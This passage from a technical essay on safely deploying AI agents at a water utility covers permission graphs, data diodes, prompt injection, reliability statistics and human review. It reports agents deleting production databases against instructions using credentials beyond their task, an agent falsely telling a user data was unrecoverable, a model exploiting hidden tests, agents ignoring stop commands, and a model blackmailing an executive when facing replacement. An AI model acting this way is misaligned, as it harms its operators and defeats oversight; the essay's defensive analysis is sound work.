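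Often, though, the utility wants the agent to have some influence on the controller, but only through a reviewer. Rushby's example of such a policy is a device that encrypts messages before sending them to a network. The plain text must influence what reaches the network, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses. A diagram of the policy has arrows from the plain text to those two units and from them to the network, but no arrow directly from the plain text to the network. The utility's version has an arrow from the agent to a review and another from the review to the controller.

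Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to define this kind of mediated influence was incorrect. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment, which showed that the order of events matters. The plain side may influence the network only if one of the permitted units acts in between. So the utility's review has to come after the agent's final version and before the change. If the engineer approves a chlorine target on Monday and the agent revises it on Tuesday, the revision has not been reviewed.

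Rushby notes that what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Likewise, a diagram in which every proposal goes through an engineer cannot show whether the engineer reads each one.

### Drawing the graph

An organisation can turn these ideas into a procedure that needs a whiteboard and access to the permission settings:

1. Draw a node for every agent, program, data store, machine and person. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first can change what the second does, by acting or by failing to act.
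2. Mark the nodes that perform critical functions.
3. Draw each expert review as its own node, separate from the person who performs it.
4. Cover up the review nodes and follow the arrows forward from the agent's output.
5. If no arrow leads to a critical node, the output needs no further review. If one does, add a review, close the path, or show that the remaining barriers are sufficient even if the agent is always wrong.

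In a diagram of how an agent's output can reach a critical system, each review needs its own node, separate from the reviewer, because reviewers do other things too. The maintenance planner, for example, approves work orders but also reads the agent's notes and phones the control room about them. Covering up the planner to look for paths that bypass review would also hide the path through those phone calls.

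A computer can search the graph instantly. Drawing the arrows correctly is harder, because they have to reflect what each account permits and what each cable carries, and job descriptions list only the intended connections. Rushby describes an earlier attempt to verify software by removing its intended channels and proving that the remaining parts were isolated from each other, a method that was subtly flawed. The graph is a good way to find paths, but a search that finds none is weaker than a proof that none exist.

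In this invented example, a utility maps the permissions of its maintenance-scheduling agent and finds six paths from the agent's output to a critical system. On the most obvious path, the agent reads the historian and drafts a weekly list, the planner reviews and approves it, and technicians do the work.

| Path to a critical function | Kind | Review on the way? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work order sends a technician to dismantle a dosing pump that is in use | Command | Yes, the planner's approval | None |
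| The agent's account can mark its own orders as approved | Credential | No | An account that can only create drafts |
| The agent can correct readings that the pump-scheduling software uses | Data | No | Read-only access to a copy of the historian |
| Long queries freeze the trend displays in the control room | Shared resource | No | The same copy, on a separate server |
| Operators choose which pump to run from the agent's health scores | Advice | No | Keep the scores out of the control room, or have an engineer check them |
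| The list leaves out the standby pump | Omission | No | A fixed program adds every overdue critical machine to the list |

The last remedy prevents the agent from postponing critical work by leaving it off the list. If the agent proposes skipping the standby pump's overhaul in March, the pump still appears on the list with the agent's reason, and the planner has to accept or refuse the postponement.

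Scheduled maintenance doesn't prevent every fault. The pump might start to vibrate in April, long before its overhaul is due, and the agent might fail to detect it. If a technician still checks the dosing pumps every week, the pump is as well protected as it was before the utility bought the agent. But if the utility cancelled the weekly check to save money, the agent is the only check for vibration, and its failure to report a fault becomes a path to the critical system. Keeping the weekly check for a few critical machines closes that path but gives up some of the savings that justified the agent.

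With all the remedies in place, the agent's output can still reach the pumps only through the planner's approval. Its working notes, trend charts and draft lists can go unreviewed as long as they go no further than the planner.

### Ways to close a path

Read-only access is the cheapest measure, but its protection is the easiest to overestimate. It prevents the agent from sending commands or writing false data, but somebody may still act on the agent's conclusions. The agent can also slow down whatever it reads, so the utility gives it a copy to read instead.

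One-way data transfer is a stronger barrier because it depends on hardware. A data diode, a common device for this, has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other end. Readings flow out to the business network, and no signal can come back along the same fibre, whatever passwords the agent has found. The barrier fails if anyone installs a second connection, for example for a supplier's remote support, or if an engineer carries the agent's file back into the plant on a memory stick.

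Credentials should grant as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, so that one agent cannot use another's permissions. They also warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system. The agent still relies on the permissions it received at start-up, so it can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request.

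Critical functions are best served by separating the right to propose a change from the right to commit it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, apply this separation to telecommunications. In their design, a language model interprets what the operator wants, gathers evidence and drafts a configuration change. Separate controllers, along with verification and authorisation steps, determine whether and how the change takes effect, and there are procedures for reversing it. They distinguish what a system can infer from what it can verify and what it has authority to execute, so a better model improves the inference without gaining authority.

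The separation fails if the agent holds the account that commits changes or the one that records approvals, or if it can edit a proposal after approval. If the duty operator approves a chlorine target of 0.8 milligrams per litre, the program that commits the change must send 0.8, even if the number in the agent's file has since changed. This program can be short enough for engineers to verify completely, which is impossible for the model.

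### Instructions hidden in incoming data

An agent's inputs matter as much as its outputs, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can place an instruction in an email, a web page or a supplier's document, and the agent may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They add that a tool can send instructions back to the model that calls it.

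The utility is badly exposed because one agent runs all six of its tasks. Anyone can email customer service. If the agent carries notes from one task to the next, a sentence in a billing complaint could influence the chlorine target it proposes that afternoon.

Another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, lets a subject read less trusted data but then lowers the subject's trust level to match. By that rule, an agent that has read a stranger's email should be trusted no more than the stranger. The utility should therefore use separate agents with separate memories and accounts, and the agent that answers customers should do nothing else.

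Prompt injection also changes how the graph should be drawn. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent has broad rights to change files on company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. The agent's permissions allow many more arrows than its task suggests. An assessor should draw all the arrows the permissions allow, since an attacker may use any of them.

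The agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions, but write that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. An expert reviewer can still stop a harmful proposal whatever caused it, although an attacker who knows about the reviewer will try to make the proposal look reasonable.

### Barriers that were not there

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

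The agent searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent deleted the data in nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Crane believed that several barriers protected the data. He thought that the key worked only for domains and that the backups would survive the loss of the data. The agent also had written instructions against destructive actions. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), describes another missing barrier. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

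Crane writes that every Railway key had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that some were limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a key did not make the choice between them clear. Both accounts can be largely right, because limiting a key to one project does not limit it to one operation, such as changing domains. Railway recovered all the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the request arrives.

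The graph would have prevented this only if somebody had tested what the key could do. Crane inferred what the key could do from the purpose he had created it for, and a diagram based on the same belief would have been just as wrong.

The earlier deletion at SaaStr, a community for software companies, involved an even simpler mistake. SaaStr had assumed that the preview version of an application used a separate database from the live version, but both used the same one. In July 2025, its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building the application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

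In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze.

The agent's output could also have affected the system through the person who read it. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he later told Fortune that he had relied on this. The claim was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had given up, the data would have stayed lost.

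The two accidents show that a written instruction is a weak barrier. In both cases the agent had been told not to do what it did, and the host responded by changing what the software permits. Neither company ran a critical function in the sense used here, and two publicised accidents are not enough to establish how often such accidents happen. Specialists make similar mistakes about isolation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached outside organisations from test environments the companies had believed were isolated.

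### Whether advice always counts

A shift summary doesn't change any settings, but someone reads it before working on the plant. The rule leaves out one of the most likely ways for an agent to cause harm unless it counts this reading as a path to a critical system. But then every useful output in a control room has such a path, and the rule exempts only outputs that nobody uses.

An AI agent's advice reaches a critical function when somebody could take or skip a critical action based on that advice alone. A human reader is not automatically a barrier, because it depends on what else the reader can see. For example, if an operator has to read a valve's position indicator before relying on the valve, and does so every time, a wrong summary causes some confusion but no harm.

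Checking the indicator every time is a demanding condition, and operators who only usually check can still act on a wrong summary. Suppose the summary always describes the closed valve as open, two fires a year require that valve, and operators check the indicator nine times in ten. They would still rely on the wrong position 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The nine-in-ten rate is an assumption, and real operators may check less often.

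The utility can close this path by changing how the summary is made. A fixed program copies the most important facts directly from the instruments and the operators' own entries: valve positions, equipment out of service, and safety devices that somebody has switched off. The agent writes the rest, and the program blocks it from describing those items. An error in the agent's part might then waste an hour of the night shift's time, so the utility can leave that part unreviewed.

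An agent that ranks alarms can hide a critical one from the operator even though every alarm stays on the list. When there are few alarms, the operator reads them all and the order hardly matters. During a major fault there may be 300, and an operator who has time to read only ten will miss a dosing failure ranked 140th. Telling the operator to check the full list would defeat the purpose of ranking it. Fixed logic should therefore display the critical alarms separately, in an order that engineers have reviewed in advance, and the agent should rank only the others.

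Customers are the least protected readers of an agent's output. A parent who asks whether the water is safe for a baby's bottle has only the reply to rely on, while the duty operator can check an output against instruments. For questions about water quality, the agent should choose from answers that an expert has approved for current conditions, or pass the question to a person.

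## How reliable agents are and what testing can prove

Closing a path protects the water supply even if the agent is often wrong, but some paths have to stay open. If the utility wants the agent to propose chlorine targets, it needs to know how often a proposal would be dangerous and what evidence could show that this is rare. The rule's first premise is that nobody can produce evidence strong enough for a critical function. This is correct for the strictest standards, for reasons engineers understood long before language models existed. For looser standards, an operator willing to take the time may be able to produce that evidence.

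### What an average leaves out

Developers usually report the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their runs on ten maintenance tasks. The first completes the same eight tasks every time and fails the other two. The second completes each of the ten tasks in four runs out of five. A utility can give the first agent its eight tasks and keep the other two for its staff, but the second agent may fail any task on any day.

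Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took a finer set of measures from safety engineering. They score consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of errors, all separately from average success. Their formula for consistent outcomes is

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share of runs of one task that succeed, and the sum covers all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that fails everything every time also scores 1, so the figure is useful only next to the average.

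Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its ordinary success rate. They made tools fail 20% of the time, altered data formats and paraphrased the instructions. Most models handled the tool failures and new formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased. At the utility, two operators who word the same request differently could get different schedules.

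Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an engineer find the failures. Recent models are better calibrated than older ones. On one of the two benchmarks, however, their stated confidence doesn't separate successes from failures noticeably better than that of older models, and some of the newest models do worse.

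Severity is the hardest of the four to estimate from a small test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $2 million. The average failure then costs about $2,100, but a test that produces 50 failures has a 95% chance of containing no expensive ones. In that case, the engineers will conclude that failures cost $100. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall score for a similar reason, since an average can hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

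Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one with 165 tasks for a general assistant and the other with 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Average success rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the general-assistant tasks. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base and that combining the measures in other ways could give different results.

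Developers have begun to publish some results from repeated runs themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that its new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. The model's average score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times in five. A manager who sees only the average cannot tell how many questions are safe to leave to the model.

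### Long tasks and time horizons

An agent takes many steps, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads a drawing at the start builds the next steps on the misreading. Suppose one run in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none. The average is still one error per 100 steps, but 90% of runs are clean, compared with 37% if errors were independent. However, ten errors with a common cause are also more likely to get past several barriers together. Agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the 37% figure illustrates the risk of long chains but is not a forecast of how many runs will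 be clean.

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tracked since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR gives an agent six runs at each task and fits a curve that relates its success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Both measure how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can safely run alone.

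In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's October data file, gives 95% confidence intervals of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.6 to 6.7 hours for the 80% horizon. Across the recent models in the file, the 80% horizon is roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

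METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so a result of "at least 16 hours" mainly reflects a shortage of long tasks. Some of the task lengths are also estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

An operator of critical equipment would want a 99% horizon, or something stricter. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. A rough extension of the standard curve through the two figures for Mythos Preview, using 17.4 hours as the central estimate at 50%, reaches 99% success at tasks of about three and a half minutes and 99.99% at two-thirds of a second. No real task is that short, so this extrapolation mostly shows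 that a long 50% horizon implies little about rare failures.

Even the three-and-a-half-minute figure is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Cutting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may therefore do little to make each piece more reliable.

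Cheating by newer models has made the 50% horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Metavert lists the 50% horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A utility faces the same problem if it rewards a scheduling agent for clearing alarms, since the agent can clear them by changing the alarm limits.

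METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, while progress on tasks with automatic scoring remained exponential. Several of the utility's tasks are closer to designing evaluations than to tasks with automatic scoring. For example, no program can check whether a shift summary has left out the one remark that mattered.

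### Agents in real operations

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. Data from inside AI companies also suggest that agents are less reliable on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison with METR's time horizons is imperfect because METR times people who are new to a system. An expert who knows the system does the same job much faster, so the job counts as shorter in the company data.

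In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's internal figures also show that agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. The Russian news site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, 72% when answering technical questions, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, which makes progress over time hard to judge.

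Research on network and computer operations shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for agents that retrieve measurements, diagnose incidents, plan configuration changes and carry them out. It found the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete for changing configurations and for agents that act continuously without a person. The evidence is incomplete partly because few operators will let an experimental agent reconfigure a live network, so nobody has good figures on how often it would fail.

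Performance described as "comparatively strong" can still include many errors. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave language models 335 failures from three business software systems, along with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The models had to identify details such as the faulty component, the time of the fault and its cause. The best, Claude 3.5 with an agent built for the purpose, solved 11%. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the score no longer shows what agents can do. It does show that models can be much worse at diagnosing failures from raw records than at answering questions about those records.

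Of the well-studied systems, heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in buildings is the most similar to the utility's pumps. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in HVAC. Four had reached a pilot, and none reported sustained use in operation. The reviewers judged no application ready for industry now, three ready in the near term and 63 suitable only for research.

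A nearly perfect benchmark score can mislead. In one of these studies, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model further to diagnose faults in air-handling units, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 29.5% to almost 100%. The model also worked on air-handling units it had not seen before, but the researchers had to train it again separately for chillers and for the boxes that control airflow to single rooms. In another study, by Xiao and Xu, a group of agents gave different recommendations for running the plant when the researchers repeated the same procedure. An average score on one benchmark would not reveal the lack of robustness in the first study or the inconsistency in the second.

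### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that an agent passes every test. How low is its failure rate? If it fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

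Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

Benchmarks are far too small to support such claims. A perfect record on the 26 airline tasks would only show that the agent fails less than about 11% of the time on tasks of that kind. With a perfect record on METR's 228 tasks, that upper bound would still be about 1.3%.

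At the utility, how reliable the agent must be at chlorine dosing depends on the other barriers. In the earlier estimate, the agent proposes one target a week, the operator approves one dangerous target in five, and the trip fails one time in 100. Keeping overdoses to the accepted rate of one in 5,000 years then requires that at most one proposed target in 520 be dangerous, which takes about 1,560 trials to show. Without the operator's check, the limit is one in 2,600, which takes about 7,800 trials.

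At one proposal a week, 7,800 live trials would take 150 years. In a simulator, at ten minutes each on thirty computers, they would take less than two days. The premise that nobody can show an agent to be reliable enough is therefore too sweeping. Whether testing can show this depends on the required rate, and a good trip can make that rate practical to demonstrate, provided that the simulator is realistic and the trials are independent.

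### Why testing cannot show very low rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA researchers (Butler and Finelli, 1993), examines whether testing can show that software meets the most demanding standards. Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take about 34 years.

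Engineers had hoped to solve this problem with redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, and fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli objected that the independence needs proof too. Showing by testing that joint failures are that rare takes 300 million trials, the same number as for a single program with that failure rate. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those cases, far more than independence would predict.

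Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe about a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If that person began with no view about the failure rate, with every rate equally plausible, the probability that the system survives a further time *t* is

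*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without one. Confidence over a longer period requires a longer record, and nobody can collect a billion failure-free hours before the system enters service. Someone who starts with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from testing. For conventional software, the reasons include a readable design, a mathematical proof of some properties and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all of these together fall well short of what the highest reliability targets require.

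Engineers have weaker reasons to trust a language model than a dosing controller. They can read the controller's formula, but they can't yet read a model's billions of learned parameters in the same way, so the case for the model's reliability has to rest almost entirely on testing. Faster simulators don't make testing sufficient for very rare failures, because an event that happens once in a billion hours is probably one that the simulator's designers never thought to include.

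### When a perfect record misleads

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the mix of conditions that the tester sampled. Suppose the river floods on 1% of days. If the utility draws its 7,800 trials at random from all days, about 78 fall on flood days. Even if the agent passes all of them, its failure rate during floods could be nearly 4%. A function that matters most in emergencies therefore needs thousands of trials under emergency conditions, but the utility may have records of only three emergencies.

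Repeated runs of the same task also don't count as independent trials. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the utility writes 100 scenarios and runs each 78 times, it has 7,800 runs but only 100 different situations. If the agent never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate in new situations is therefore about 3%, not one in 2,600.

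The scoring can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Correcting such errors made agents look better. On long tasks, scoring errors can instead make agents look better than they are. Metavert cites METR's finding that, on tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs counted as successes were found on review to be illegitimate.

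A new model also makes much of the old evidence obsolete. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. An agent that made one proposal a week would have completed about thirteen live trials in that time. Even if the new model is better on average, it can still fail in new ways on the cases the utility cares about. Changing the prompt or adding a tool raises the same doubt on a smaller scale.

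The most troubling possibility is that an agent behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but it was linked to a difference in an Anthropic experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

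The scenario was contrived, and a model's stated conclusion may not drive its behaviour. But if a model does treat tests differently, running more trials won't help, because even 30,000 perfect results would show only how it behaves in tests. Similarly, a failure rate from ordinary use doesn't predict how an agent will perform when an attacker is searching for the one input that works. Rabanser and colleagues excluded such attacks from their measures.

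### People make mistakes too

It is fair to object that the operators whom agents assist or replace have never passed 30,000 trials either. Nuclear engineers have tried to put numbers on human mistakes for decades. The standard source is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), which estimates the probability of error for typical control-room tasks:

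| Task | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that only labels distinguish | 3 in 1,000 |
| Skipping a step in a long written procedure with boxes to tick | 3 in 1,000 |
| Skipping a step when the operator should use the written procedure but doesn't | 5 in 100 |
| Team fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| Team fails to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

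Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement and gave wide margins of uncertainty. The objection is still serious given the table, because a good agent might do better than a team that misses one diagnosis in ten during the first ten minutes. If it does, keeping the agent out of the control room would reduce safety.

The human figures are not directly comparable with agent scores, however, because they mostly describe single actions, whereas an agent's score describes a whole task. An operator who skips 3 steps in 1,000 has a 26% chance of skipping at least one in a 100-step procedure. METR's time horizons also make people look better than they are, because METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. A fair test would give operators and agents the same faults, screens and time limit, and would count severe errors separately.

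An agent with the same error rate as a person can be more dangerous, because an organisation uses many copies of it. The copies have the same parameters, so if they also have the same instructions and read the same misleading bulletin, they will often make the same mistake. Human operators are less likely to do so because they differ in their training, their experience and when they are tired. Randomness in the model varies the copies' answers somewhat, which helps on tasks where an agent sometimes succeeds. On the third of tasks where GPT-5 always failed, more copies would only have added wrong answers.

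This matters for the official suggestion that several agents should approve moderately risky actions. Suppose three agents vote, and each is wrong one time in 100. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 votes. If all three share half of their errors, the majority is wrong about once in 200, so adding two agents only halves the error rate.

Buying the agents from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

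People's errors aren't fully independent either. Colleagues learn from the same manuals and defer to the same supervisor, and Swain and Guttmann adjust for this. They put the chance that a second person errs after the first has erred at 5% or a little more when dependence is low, at least 50% when it is high, and 100% when it is complete. Copies of one model that work from the same inputs belong near the top of that scale.

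One advantage of copies over a workforce is that engineers can correct a known mistake in every copy on the same day, while each human operator has to learn the lesson separately. But someone has to find the mistake first, and another copy of the model is poorly placed to do so.

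## What expert review catches and what it misses

The rule's second premise is that a qualified reviewer finds enough of an agent's mistakes. The earlier chlorine-target example assumed that an expert catches 80% of harmful changes. In three experiments from 2026, people reviewing an agent's work caught between 14% and 60% of the faults or unwanted actions that the experimenters had planted. Few of these reviewers were experts in the rule's sense, and a trained operator may do better, but an organisation should measure how much its own reviewers catch before relying on 80%.

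### Review as a detector

A reviewer can let a harmful output through or stop a sound one. The hit rate, *d* in the earlier formula, is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops. An operator who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate but would also block the sound outputs needed to run the pumps.

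An approval rate doesn't measure how much review catches or misses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97% and infers that many people click through by reflex. That may be true, but careful review of a good agent would also produce a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

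Suppose that the company with forty plants sends all its agents' proposals to one control centre. An operator there decides on 400 proposals a shift, stops 80% of the harmful ones and mistakenly stops 2% of the sound ones. If a share *p* of the proposals is harmful, the share of the operator's objections that are justified is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Harmful proposals | How often one arrives | Justified objections |
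|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 a shift | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 a shift | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Every 2.5 shifts | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 25 shifts | 0.4% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the operator's objections are mistaken. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the operator objects about eight times a shift, and nearly all of those objections delay sound work. Site managers will complain, and the operator will probably start approving doubtful proposals.

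People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In that last step, tools became ten times rarer, but the number the volunteers missed fell only about fivefold. Reviewing a proposed change to a pump schedule is a different task, but if the same effect holds in a control room, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as those errors become rarer, which will cancel part of every improvement in the agent.

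### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to work out when oversight reduces risk. In their account, the person must have the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own attention and actions, and want to prevent the harm. In a control room, this comes down to five practical requirements:

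- Power: the operator can stop the action before it takes effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the case of an OpenClaw agent that began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and carried on despite repeated stop commands.
- Evidence: the operator can see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 incident reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a command to run a script, for example, authorises whatever the script contains.
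- Time: 400 approvals in an eight-hour shift leave 72 seconds each, without a break. Ten minutes spent on one doubtful proposal use up the time for eight others.
- Skill: the operator knows what a sensible chlorine target looks like after heavy rain.
- Motive: the operator gains nothing by approving and loses nothing by objecting.

The requirements depend on each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less well informed than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. An operator who cannot really refuse may stop trying to understand the proposal.

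Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Managers can use this as a test. If it would be unfair to blame the duty operator for approving a bad target, because the screen showed only the number and the agent's reasons, the approval was not expert review. Even when an approval passes this test, someone still has to measure the hit rate.

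### The ironies of automation

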